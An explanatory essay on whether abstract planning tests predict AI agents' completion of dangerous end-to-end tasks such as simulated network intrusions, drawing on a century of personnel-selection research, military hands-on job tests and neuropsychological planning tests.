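# Do abstract planning tests predict whether AI agents can complete dangerous tasks?

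## What is being predicted, and from what

AI developers and government institutes test new language models for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls such tests frontier capability assessments. Evaluators can use very different kinds of test. In a short puzzle, a model reads about some blocks to restack or parcels to deliver and writes a list of moves, and a program checks whether the moves reach the goal. In a long task on live machines, the model starts with access to one computer in a practice network and must reach a protected file several machines away, which takes hundreds of commands, many of which fail.

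A model solves the puzzle by producing a correct plan. On the network it must also carry out the plan, and it may find that the password needed at step four has expired and have to find another. Whether success at the puzzle predicts success on the network is an empirical question. Personnel psychologists have studied the human version for about a century, asking whether an employer learns more from a short ability test or from watching applicants do part of the job.

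### Agents, tests and scores

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools (a command line, a web browser), a memory of what it has done and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. A language model that acts this way over many steps is an agent. The same model in two harnesses makes two agents, which sometimes get quite different results, so a score on a long task always measures the model and harness together.

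Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that should lead to a goal. Execution means carrying the actions out, seeing what happened and changing course where necessary. A working agent does both together, because every surprise requires more planning. A planning test scores a proposed sequence of actions without having the model carry out a real task. An end-to-end test requires the agent to complete a whole task in a working environment.

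In psychology, the predictor is the score used to make a forecast, and the criterion is the performance being forecast. Here the predictor is the planning score and the criterion is completion of the end-to-end test.

The criterion, meaning the performance a test is supposed to predict, also has to be constructed. The US armed services had to do this when they built hands-on job tests to check their entrance exam against real performance. According to the National Academies' *The Development of Job Performance Measures*, researchers first listed everything a job contained (the Air Force questionnaire for jet engine mechanics had 559 questions about tasks alone). They then reduced the list to the essential tasks, removed those that were too expensive or too dangerous to test, and sampled from the rest. Anyone who builds a simulated network attack makes the same cuts, so a completion rate of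 35% applies only to the tasks that were kept.

### One correlation, worked through

The validity coefficient is the correlation between the predictor and the criterion. Suppose five models take a planning test and then attempt a set of end-to-end tasks. The scores in the first two columns are invented, and the last column shows the completion rate on the best-fitting straight line for each planning score.

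| Model | Planning score | Tasks completed (%) | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 32 |
| D | 80 | 35 | 48 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 56 |

The mean planning score is 58 and the mean completion rate is 30. For each model, take the distance from both means and multiply the two: model A lies 38 below the one and 25 below the other, which gives 950. The five products add up to 2,700. Dividing by the spread of the two sets of scores puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1:

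$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{2700}{\sqrt{3280 \times 2650}} \approx 0.92$$

This is very high compared with results from research on humans. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the best common single predictor of job performance at 0.42.

Squaring r gives 0.84, the share of the variance in completion rates (the average squared distance from their mean) that the straight line reproduces. This does not mean that the planning score forecasts 84% of tasks correctly. It also does not mean that planning accounts for 84% of what an agent needs, because larger models might simply be better at both tests. The value of r also doesn't show how high the completion rates are. If every rate in the table were halved, r would still be 0.92, although the five models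 would be much less worrying.

Squaring can also make a modest predictor look worthless, since an r of 0.3 becomes 0.09. But Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, point out that the practical value of a selection method is directly proportional to r itself. If the selected cases average one standard deviation above the mean on the predictor, they will average r standard deviations above the mean on the criterion, provided the relation is linear. A laboratory that can fully test only some of its models, and picks them by a planning score with an r of 0.3, gets 30% of the benefit that a perfect predictor would give.

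A high r can also sit alongside a bad forecast. Take away model E and the correlation among the other four rises to 0.96. An evaluator who fitted a line to those four would forecast a completion rate of 42% for a new model with a planning score of 90. Model E completes 70%. (Five cases are very few in any case. On the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.92 runs from about 0.17 to 0.99.)

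Psychologists distinguish predictive studies, which test applicants and measure their work later, from concurrent studies, which test people who already hold the job. About 80% of the studies in the human meta-analyses are concurrent, according to Sackett and colleagues. A correlation across existing AI models is also concurrent evidence, but the safety question is usually about the next model.

### Signs and samples

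In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell objected to the way their field combined its standard method of validating tests with the use of tests as signs. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) quotes their description of signs as "indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways". A sample is a piece of the behaviour itself. For a maintenance mechanic, an intelligence test is a sign, while a test that involves repairing a gearbox and aligning a motor is a sample, which psychologists call a work sample test.

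An employer using a sign reasons from the score to an underlying trait and then from the trait to the job, and either step can fail. An employer using a sample relies only on what Wernimont and Campbell called behavioural consistency, the idea that people who have done a thing well will probably do it well again. James Asher and James Sciarrino later made the idea more precise, writing that the most valid information "seems to have a point-to-point correspondence with the criterion" (quoted in *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors*). The human evidence leans the same way, since Sackett and colleagues find that job-specific predictors do better on average than measures of general traits.

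It is less settled why work samples should predict better. Smith discusses several explanations, two of which apply to AI agents with little change. The first is that abilities interact. An agent that plans well but misreads error messages may complete nothing, and so may an agent that reads every message but cannot plan, yet adding up separate scores for the two skills would rate both agents as middling. A work sample tests the abilities together, as they are used on the job. The second explanation, which gives work samples less credit, is that they may measure experience rather than aptitude. For a language model, the equivalent of experience would be training text that happened to include solutions to similar exercises.

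Tests that resemble the job can also fail to predict performance. Smith reports a 1971 study of sewing machine operators by Gordon Inskeep, in which three tests that closely copied the movements of shirt-making had practically no correlation with what the operators earned at piece rates. Earnings may have been a poor criterion, and a poor criterion can lower a validity coefficient just as a poor test can.

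A planning test belongs near the sign end. Restacking blocks is harmless in itself, so the score matters only if it indicates an ability that an attack would also require. A test that asks the model to write an attack plan for a described network is closer to a sample because it shares some steps with the real task, though it still leaves out execution. An end-to-end test is a sample. It is the criterion for the planning test, but it is also a predictor of what an agent would do to a real, defended network, which evaluators will not observe. For much the same reason, Smith regards the line between predictor and criterion as superficial for work samples. He also passes on a warning from Ivan Robertson and Rajvinder Kandola that a correlation between two job-like tests may show only that they measure the same thing consistently, which does not establish that either predicts performance on the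 job. A high correlation between agents' scores on two simulated networks could mean the same.

Samples also explain little about why someone succeeds or fails. Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro (2018), in *Admission testing for higher education*, had applicants to a psychology degree study two chapters of the first-year textbook and sit an exam on them. They expected the scores to reflect cognitive ability, among other traits, because cognitive ability also predicts grades. The exam predicted later grades well, but its scores showed no relation to cognitive ability. *A trial studying approach to predict college achievement* argues that traits are unnecessary if the behaviour can be sampled reliably. That is reasonable for university admissions but less so for AI safety. If an agent fails a simulated attack and the evaluator does not know which ability it lacked, the evaluator cannot tell whether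 a better harness would supply it.

### Why evaluators want a cheap predictor

Samples may predict better, but the first obstacle to running an end-to-end test every time is the amount of time, staff and computing power it takes. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code through which developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. For most serious risks, it treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for preparing, running and analysing an evaluation. Developers also have to provide staff, engineers to find bugs that lower the scores, and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. They must also work on elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance in a test, for instance by adapting the harness or training the model further. Their elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could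 manage themselves. A planning test with automatic scoring needs far less of all this, and a developer can repeat it for every version of a model.

Running the task can also be dangerous. The US services left some military duties out of their hands-on tests because they were unsafe to stage, even with trained soldiers under supervision. An agent that attempts a network attack needs working attack tools and machines to use them on, and the evaluator has to keep it inside the practice network. Nobody can responsibly run a full biological weapons task. A written plan is safer to obtain, although a good attack plan may also need to be kept secret.

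The third motive is early warning. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an influential early proposal, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommended that developers study weaker models before a large training run, try to forecast from them what the new model will be able to do, and then test it at regular intervals during training. End-to-end tests serve this purpose badly while models are weak. If three successive models all complete 0% of an attack, those results show no trend from which to forecast the fourth model's performance, but planning scores may already be rising. That rise is a warning only if planning scores do predict completed attacks. The time available for such a warning can be short. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by the time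 of the report, which also covers tests from 2025.

### Planning as a listed capability

Texts that guide safety testing also list planning as a separate capability. Shevlane and colleagues included long-horizon planning in a table of nine dangerous capabilities, alongside cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. They describe a model that can make plans with many interdependent steps, in many domains and in settings new to it, without relying heavily on trial and error, and that can adapt those plans when it meets unexpected obstacles or adversaries.

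The European code, published on 10 July 2025, is the most consequential current text. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying legal duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An appendix to the safety chapter lists 14 model capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk. The seventh is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", and offensive cyber skill, autonomous operation and tool use are separate entries. The four risks that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber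 offence; and harmful manipulation. The code therefore treats planning as a possible contributor to risk, not as one of these four risks, and does not prescribe a planning test.

Under the code, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points in a model's life, and the results can trigger a full assessment. Low scores on lightweight benchmarks are also one of the conditions under which a developer may treat a new model as no riskier than an earlier one and do without independent external evaluators. The code's standard for full evaluations includes external validity, meaning that results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test.

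More recently, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) listed sustained planning among the things evaluators should examine, along with tool use, operation with less supervision and performance under unfamiliar conditions. "Sustained" and the clause about obstacles in the 2023 description both refer to planning that continues while the agent acts. A test that scores a finished list of moves covers only the planning done before the first move.

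## How well ability tests and work samples predict job performance

Psychologists have published thousands of studies of how people's test scores relate to their performance at work. They have studied general mental ability, which is whatever varied cognitive tests measure in common, more than any other predictor. For example, the general score in the US Employment Service's test battery combined tests of vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and three-dimensional space (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019, *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*). Hardly any job consists of answering such questions, so an ability test, like a planning test, is a sign.

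Most published averages are corrected figures, meaning that researchers have adjusted the correlation in their data to estimate what it would be under better conditions. One correction deals with error in the criterion, which in these studies is usually a supervisor's rating. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and Sackett and colleagues put the reliability of such ratings (roughly, the correlation between two raters) at 0.60. Dividing by the square root of the reliability estimates the correlation with an error-free rating, so an observed validity of 0.26 becomes

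$$\frac{0.26}{\sqrt{0.60}} \approx 0.34$$

The other correction adjusts for range restriction. Employees usually differ less in ability than the applicants they were chosen from, which lowers the correlation among employees. Psychologists disagree about how large this correction should be, which explains much of the change in the estimates since 1998.

### The estimates since 1998

In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of work samples at 0.54 and that of ability tests at 0.51. The comparison was uneven from the start, because the figure for ability tests was corrected for both criterion error and range restriction, while the figure for work samples was corrected only for criterion error. The data on work samples did not permit a correction for range restriction. The 0.51 comes from research for the US Department of Labor on more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, and it applies to jobs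 of medium complexity, which make up 62% of American jobs. The same research gave 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones.

Those data were also hard to check. They came from a 1984 article by Hunter and Hunter that contained no record of the studies it used, according to *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005). The meta-analysis also describes other problems in the early literature. One influential review had counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some studies had left out the middle third of workers, which inflates a correlation. In others, the person who judged the worker's performance had also given the work sample test or knew the score. Six correlations from studies with this problem averaged 0.69.

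Without such studies, the average fell to 0.26 observed and 0.33 after correction for criterion error. The 0.69 is a warning for AI evaluation too, because the same team might well write both the planning test and the simulated attack and base them on the same scenarios.

Sackett and colleagues also give 0.33 for work samples. They lowered the figure for ability tests to 0.31, mainly because they rejected the large range restriction correction in the older estimate. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and the employer scores the answers by a fixed procedure, had the highest figure, 0.42. The figure for written job knowledge tests was 0.40.

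The estimate for ability tests has since fallen again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an observed correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. Sackett and colleagues cite a possible explanation from an earlier version of that work: manufacturing jobs dominated the old data, whereas supervisors now also rate people on teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on ability.

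| Source | Predictor | Observed | Corrected | Exceeded in 90% of settings | Corrected for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Work samples | – | 0.54 | – | Criterion error |
| | General mental ability | – | 0.51 | – | Criterion error, range restriction |
| Roth and colleagues (2005) | Work samples | 0.26 | 0.33 | – | Criterion error |
| Sackett and colleagues (2023) | Structured interviews | – | 0.42 | 0.18 | Criterion error; range restriction only where the data gave a clear basis |
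| | Job knowledge tests | – | 0.40 | 0.23 | Same |
| | Work samples | – | 0.33 | 0.21 | Same |
| | General mental ability | – | 0.31 | 0.13 | Same |
| *A Contemporary Look* (2023) | General mental ability | 0.16 | 0.22 | – | Criterion error; range restriction in predictive studies only |

New hires who average one standard deviation above the mean on the ability test will perform, on average, at about the 70th percentile of all applicants if the test's validity is 0.51, and at about the 59th if it is 0.22. Hires who score equally high on a work sample with a validity of 0.33 will perform, on average, at about the 63rd.

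### How much the results vary

Validities differ widely between studies. The table's fifth column gives the lower end of the 80% credibility interval, the range that holds the middle 80% of validities after allowing for chance differences between samples. This range runs from 0.21 to about 0.45 for work samples and is wider for ability tests, from 0.13 to about 0.49.

If both distributions are roughly normal, a randomly chosen work sample study will have a higher true validity than a randomly chosen ability study about 55% of the time. With the newer ability figure of 0.22, this rises to about 78%. However, the newer figure comes from recent ability studies, while most of the work sample studies are older, and the validity of work samples has declined as well. In the data of Roth and colleagues, the average observed validity of work samples was 0.31 in studies up to 1982 and 0.25 in later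 ones.

Samples predict better than signs on average, but work samples have only a small advantage over ability tests. The advantage is clearer at the low end, where the value is 0.21 for work samples and 0.13 for ability tests. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a risk-averse employer might choose a predictor by its low-end value, and an evaluator who worries mainly about being badly misled would have reason to do the same.

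The results for job knowledge tests also don't fit well with a simple version of the theory. These are written tests, yet on average they predict job performance better than work samples, in which people perform the tasks. How specific a test is to the job may therefore matter as much as how realistic it is.

Schmidt and Hunter argued that small samples and measurement problems caused most of the differences between studies, and that the true variation was usually small and might be zero. But Schmitt and colleagues (1984) had already found a good deal of variation that sample size did not explain. They had also found that ability tests did not predict performance better than work samples. Sackett and colleagues suspect that results differ partly because test quality and definitions of good performance vary. Many of the studies they reviewed don't record what the supervisors were asked to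 rate.

### Where ability tests do better

Ability tests predict performance in training better than performance on the job. Schmidt and Hunter give a validity of 0.56 for training programmes. Salgado and Moscoso reviewed 467 technical reports on the Employment Service's battery and found an observed correlation of 0.36 with success in training, or 0.59 after correction. Sackett and colleagues add that nobody had yet rechecked the training figures for the range restriction problem that led to lower estimates for job performance. Part of the result may also arise because training grades often come from written tests, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on others.

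Ability tests can also be used with people who cannot yet do the job. A welding test shows little about applicants who have never held a torch, except that they cannot weld yet, but an ability test can still rank them because it indicates who will learn. Schmidt and Hunter report that ability affects performance mostly because people with higher ability learn more about the job and learn it faster. The direct effect of ability is only about 20% as large as its effect through job knowledge in non-supervisory jobs, and about 50% as large in supervisory jobs.

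The exception that matters most for AI agents concerns the criterion. When researchers replace the supervisor's rating with an observed test of practical tasks, ability tends to predict it somewhat better. Salgado and Moscoso compared three criteria in jobs of medium complexity, using the same ability score:

| Criterion | Samples | People | Observed validity | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
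| Work sample tests | 9 | 562 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Supervisors' ratings | 214 | 17,977 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Production records | 7 | 357 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

We would expect this order if ability matters more to what people can do while someone is watching than to what they do on an ordinary day. But before correction, the validity for work samples is only 0.04 higher than for ratings, and that difference is based on nine small samples. None of those studies reported the reliability of its work sample, so Salgado and Moscoso used a value of 0.84 from other research. Job complexity made a larger difference than the choice between these two criteria. For supervisors' ratings, the corrected validity rose from 0.34 in simple jobs to 0.50 in the most complex ones, and a multi-stage network attack presumably belongs with the complex jobs.

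### Hands-on tests in the US armed services

So far, this section has compared ability tests and work samples as predictors of supervisors' ratings. For AI agents, the question is whether an abstract test predicts performance on a sample of the real work, so the relevant human figure is the correlation between ability tests and work samples. Roth and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.32, which is probably too low because of range restriction. Military studies that corrected for range restriction suggested 0.48.

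The best evidence comes from hands-on job tests that the US armed services developed in a joint project in the 1980s. Until then, the services had mostly validated their entrance exam against training grades. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), those grades were no longer credible as evidence for the exam after mistakes in its scoring scale drew the attention of Congress, and the Defense Department wanted to compare exam scores with a measure as close as possible to actual work. In a hands-on test, a soldier might have to repair a broken radio while a trained observer used a checklist to record which steps he performed correctly.

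Scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which combines the verbal and mathematical parts of the entrance exam, correlated positively with hands-on performance in all 23 jobs. The median correlation was 0.26, and correlations ranged from 0.10 for air traffic controllers and jet engine mechanics to 0.49 for Marine machine gunners. After correction for range restriction, the median was 0.38 and the range was 0.13 to 0.67. In the 13 Army and Marine jobs, the services also tried combinations of subtests chosen to suit the type of job. These predicted performance slightly better than the Qualification Test in every job, with a corrected median correlation of 0.50 against 0.46.

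The Army's part of this effort was Project A, one of the largest studies of its kind. In its later stage, researchers tested 49,000 recruits in 21 occupations and followed up 11,000 of them during their first tour of duty, as Campbell and Zook report in *Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel*. Hands-on results for nine occupations, which the National Research Council collected, allow a comparison of three ways of guessing how well a soldier would do on the practical tasks:

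- The general entrance score correlated with hands-on performance at between 0.13 and 0.35.
- Ratings of the soldier's work in that particular job correlated with it at between 0.18 and 0.28.
- Written tests of job knowledge correlated with it at between 0.35 and 0.57.

Most of the validities in the first table above describe how well a test predicts ratings, and ratings were a poor guide to whether a soldier could carry out the tasks. Project A gathered about 270 variables on each soldier and reduced them to five kinds of performance. Ability tests were the best predictors of the two technical kinds. For effort and leadership, personal discipline, and fitness and bearing, measures of personality and interests added to the prediction and sometimes did better than ability tests. Ratings were a poor guide to task performance partly because they capture some of these other qualities. Hands-on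 tests and end-to-end tests of agents both leave those qualities out, so the hands-on figures are the better comparison.

#### The tasks inside the test

A test can predict some parts of a job much better than others, which a single correlation for the whole job doesn't show. The Marine Corps tested riflemen on a series of tasks and correlated their scores with an aptitude score from the entrance exam. The final column of the table below shows each correlation divided by the square root of the task's reliability, which estimates what the correlation would be if the task scores contained no measurement error.

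| Task | Correlation with aptitude | Reliability on retest | Adjusted for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land navigation | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Tactical measures | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Squad automatic weapon | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Live rifle fire | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Hand grenades | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Aptitude predicted navigation well and grenade throwing hardly at all. The correlation of 0.18 for the automatic weapon task may understate aptitude's importance, because scores on that task were so unstable that Marines who did well one day often did badly the next. Correcting for this more than doubles the correlation, though the corrected value is very uncertain because the task's reliability was only 0.20. An agent's result from a single attempt at a long attack could be just as unstable, which would make a planning test look less predictive than it is.

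The total score also depended on the weights chosen for its parts. Live rifle fire made up a quarter of it, on the advice of experts in the job. If the experts had given more weight to navigation, the entrance exam would have looked more valid, even though the exam and the Marines were the same. The same is true of an attack simulation, where the designer decides how much of the score comes from working out a route through the network and how much from getting a difficult tool to run.

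#### Knowing, describing and doing

In papers from the 1980s, including a 1986 article on ability, job knowledge and performance, John Hunter argued that someone who knows how to do a task can usually do it. He estimated correlations as high as 0.80 between job knowledge and work samples. The National Research Council doubted these estimates because they depended on large corrections and strong assumptions. In the military services' own data, knowledge and performance were clearly related but not interchangeable, with observed correlations from 0.35 to 0.61. For machinist's mates, who work in ships' engine rooms, the correlation was 0.43, or 0.55 after correcting for measurement error in both tests.

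The Air Force came closer to testing plans. In three jobs, its researchers gave some tasks as hands-on tests and others as interviews, in which airmen explained how they would do the task, step by step. The interviews let them cover work that was too dangerous, slow or expensive to stage. The results can be set beside those for the general entrance score in the same jobs:

| Job | Interview with hands-on | Entrance score with hands-on, observed | Entrance score with hands-on, corrected for range restriction |
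|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Avionic communications | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Jet engine mechanic | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

In air traffic control and engine repair, an airman's description of the work predicted his performance far better than his entrance score did. This is encouraging for tests that ask a model how it would carry out a particular attack, but less so for abstract puzzles. The figure for air traffic control may be so high because the job consists largely of deciding what to say and saying it. Some caution is necessary because the interviews and hands-on tasks formed one combined test, so anything peculiar to the session or the examiner could have affected both scores. In avionics, the entrance score was the better predictor after correction, but the correction more than doubled the observed value, so it is hard to know how much to trust the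 corrected figure.

### From people to models

The most obvious difference is the number of people in these studies. Schmidt and Hunter note that the typical validity study had between 40 and 70 employees. Results for the same test in the same kind of job varied so much that psychologists believed for decades that subtle differences between workplaces were responsible. In the late 1970s they discovered that most of the variation came from small samples.

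An evaluator may have only 20 AI models to compare. If the true correlation is 0.3, 95% of studies with 20 independent cases will produce an estimate between −0.16 and 0.66. With 55 cases, the range is 0.04 to 0.52.

AI models are not independent cases. Successive versions from one developer often share training data and methods, so one change by the developer can raise several scores in several models at once. Twenty models from five developers therefore provide less information than twenty unrelated job applicants. Psychologists overcame small samples by pooling hundreds of studies, each with new people, but pooling helps much less when the studies keep testing the same few models.

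Unlike psychologists testing soldiers, AI evaluators can run a model on the same task a hundred times from an identical starting point. Averaging the results removes much of the kind of instability that spoiled the automatic weapon scores.

People and models differ more deeply in how they acquire skill. Ability scores predict human performance largely because they predict later learning. The National Research Council's tests of 7,093 people in the military jobs show that experience raised everyone's hands-on scores, but recruits in the top aptitude group did slightly better in their first year than those in the lowest group did after more than three years. *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2024) analyzed the project's data for 31 jobs and 10,088 people and found that the entrance score predicted performance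 about equally well at every level of experience.

A language model has done most of its learning before anyone evaluates it. It can pick up facts during a task from the output of its commands, but it does not spend a year on the job getting better at intrusion. Learning on the job, the main way ability improves performance in people, therefore plays a much smaller role in a model. This is a reason to expect planning scores to predict performance less well than the human figures suggest. On the other hand, if larger models are better at both kinds of test, the scores could correlate strongly even if planning contributed little to an attack. We cannot tell from the human studies which effect is larger.

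The correlations from human workers also don't reflect abilities that everyone in a study has, however necessary those abilities are for the work. An employer doesn't test whether an electrician can remember which cable he cut ten minutes ago, because practically every applicant can. An AI agent may lack such an ability. It could write an excellent plan of attack and then lose track of which machines it had already searched, and the correlations don't account for that combination.

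## How well tests of planning predict what people do

We can learn little about planning in particular from how well general ability tests predict what people do, but other psychologists have tried to measure planning itself. Assessors rate job candidates' planning during simulated office work, neuropsychologists (who study how brain damage affects thought and behaviour) test planning with puzzles and shopping trips, and researchers on problem solving have people run imaginary factories. These tests differ in how much can still go wrong after someone has made a plan.

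### Planning ratings in assessment centres

In an assessment centre, candidates for a job or promotion do several simulated tasks while trained assessors watch. Dewberry (2024), in *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, traces the method to the selection of German officers from the late 1920s. The American wartime intelligence service later used a version of it to choose spies and saboteurs. Candidates today are more likely to hold a group discussion without an appointed leader, or to work through an in-basket, a pile of letters and messages on a manager's desk.

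Assessors rate each candidate on several qualities, which psychologists call dimensions. In 2003, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found 168 names for dimensions in 34 articles and proposed a handful of broad ones to replace them, including "organizing and planning". Their definition covers how systematically people arrange their own work and that of others, and how much they anticipate and prepare for the future (reproduced in Meriac, 2008, *A Quantitative Review and Analysis of the Constructs Underlying Assessment Center Ratings*).

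Arthur and colleagues found validities between 0.25 and 0.39 for the separate dimensions. Meriac, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions*, then pooled 48 samples and used supervisors' ratings of job performance as the criterion:

| Dimension | Observed validity | Corrected validity | Corrected correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|---|
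| Organizing and planning | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Problem solving | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Influencing others | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Communication | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Consideration of others | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Stress tolerance | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Drive | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The rating for organizing and planning had the highest validity, though its lead over problem solving is too small to matter. It predicted performance about as well as cognitive ability tests, which had a validity of 0.32 in the same data. The planning figure comes from 14 studies with 39,248 people in total. Because the median sample in the whole collection had only 148 people, a few very large studies probably supplied most of that total and largely determined the average.

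The corrected figures also use a milder correction than most of those in the previous section. Meriac and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.90 for supervisors' ratings, which reflects how consistently one supervisor fills in a form rather than how well two supervisors agree. With the 0.60 that Sackett and colleagues used, the observed correlation of 0.28 would rise to 0.36 before any adjustment for range restriction.

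The planning rating adds information that the ability score lacks. When Meriac and colleagues added it to ability and personality scores, the share of variance in job performance they could explain rose from 20% to 25%. However, they added it before the other dimensions, so the increase includes any predictive power it shares with them.

The rating from an in-basket exercise isn't comparable to a score on an abstract planning test, because it covers some of the revising and following through that a test of written plans leaves out. For example, a candidate might open the tenth letter and discover that it ruins the schedule she made after the fifth. The assessors see whether she notices and what she does about it.

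Psychologists also disagree about whether the rating measures planning at all. Dewberry reviews four studies of why assessors' ratings vary, covering nearly 4,500 candidates, from applicants for shop jobs in New Zealand to British police officers seeking promotion. Between a third and a half of the variation came from how well candidates did overall, and another quarter to a third from how well they did on particular exercises. The qualities being rated, such as planning, accounted for 1 to 2%. So assessors who were impressed by a candidate's group discussion tended to give the candidate higher marks for everything they rated in it, including planning.

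Bowler and Woehr (2006), however, found in *A meta-analytic evaluation of the impact of dimension and exercise factors* that dimensions contributed substantially to ratings, and that organizing and planning was among the better-measured ones. Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues (2011), in *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers*, used a model that also included general performance, and found in four samples that broad dimensions helped predict outside criteria. Dewberry replies that models like Bowler and Woehr's include only exercises and dimensions, so some of the variation attributed to dimensions may come from elsewhere. This objection seems right, and it weakens the case for reading 0.33 as the validity of planning. The figure may be closer to the validity of an observer's general impression of someone at work. An evaluator who reads the record of an agent's attempted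 attack and gives it a separate mark for planning could run into the same problem.

### Puzzles and errands

The Tower of London, a test designed by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, is the nearest human equivalent to the block puzzles that evaluators give language models. It has three coloured balls and three pegs, which hold up to one, two and three balls respectively. The person sees a goal arrangement and tries to reach it in as few moves as possible, moving one ball at a time. All the balls stay in view, the rules don't change and nothing interrupts the person.

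Even in this puzzle, people don't have to plan the whole sequence in advance. In the computer version that *Age differences in high frequency phasic heart rate variability and performance response* describes, participants could start moving balls immediately and continue after exceeding the minimum number of moves, so they could reach the goal partly by trial and error. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* (2025) describes a continuing dispute about what the puzzle measures. Some researchers think it captures high-level control of thought, while others think it mostly reflects lower-level procedural planning or working memory. Different ways of scoring it may also measure different things.

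The scores are also fairly noisy. *Epidemiology of body dysmorphic disorder among adolescents* cites research by Michalec and colleagues in which the puzzle's internal consistency, or how strongly scores on its separate problems correlate, ranged from 0.33 to 0.60. In a different study, healthy young adults took the test twice, a week apart, and their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.74. This noise limits what the puzzle can predict. If planning ability had a true correlation of 0.50 with a perfectly measured everyday task, a puzzle with a reliability of 0.60 would show a correlation of about 0.39, and one with a reliability of 0.33 about 0.29.

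Shallice and his colleague Paul Burgess designed the Multiple Errands Test to test behaviour that such puzzles leave out. Participants went to Lamb's Conduit Street, near the National Hospital in London, with a list of errands, such as buying a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, and finding out what they needed to know to send a postcard. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible. Each errand is easy by itself, but it is hard to remember the others while doing one and to decide when to move on, because nothing in one shop reminds participants of their errands elsewhere.

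*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three patients whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a variety of tests of frontal lobe function. But all three had severe difficulty with two tests that involved several fairly simple, open-ended tasks over 15 to 30 minutes. One was the errands test, and the other required them to divide their time between six tasks. They typically spent too long on one task and neglected the rest.

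These three patients show that good scores on standard tests don't guarantee that someone can organise a simple set of errands. They are far too few to show how common the problem is, or how strongly test scores would correlate with performance on errands in a larger group. Brain injuries can also separate abilities that normally go together, so a good test score may be a much more reliable sign of this ability in healthy people.

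The unusual cases are informative for AI agents, though. Studies of employees probably miss the ability to keep a short list of errands in mind because nearly everyone has it. In these patients, an injury had disrupted something like this ability but left their intelligence scores intact, and nothing about how language models are trained rules out a similar combination.

*Available Virtual Reality-Based Tools for Executive Functions*, a 2022 review of tests of planning and self-control, extends the criticism to traditional tests in general. It concludes from several studies that these tests cannot reliably predict how people cope with the complexity of real life. One of the three works it cites for this is the study of three patients, so its conclusion is not fully independent of that study. The conclusion is also compatible with a modest correlation, of a size that would be respectable in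 personnel selection.

The same review describes a version of the Tower of London that Campbell and colleagues built with three-dimensional graphics for brain scanner studies. It looks more realistic than a drawing on a card, but people still move one ball at a time towards a fixed goal. How well a test predicts people's performance on errands probably depends less on its graphics than on whether they have to keep several unfinished tasks in mind.

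### Running a simulated factory

In the early 1980s psychologists, many of them German, began writing computer simulations of jobs such as mayor of a small town. *Overemphasized “g”* describes these simulations, which researchers now call complex problem-solving tasks or microworlds. The situation changes over time and in response to the person's decisions, and the person has to discover some of the rules along the way. A plan made at the start can soon be out of date, much as it can for an AI agent inside a computer network.

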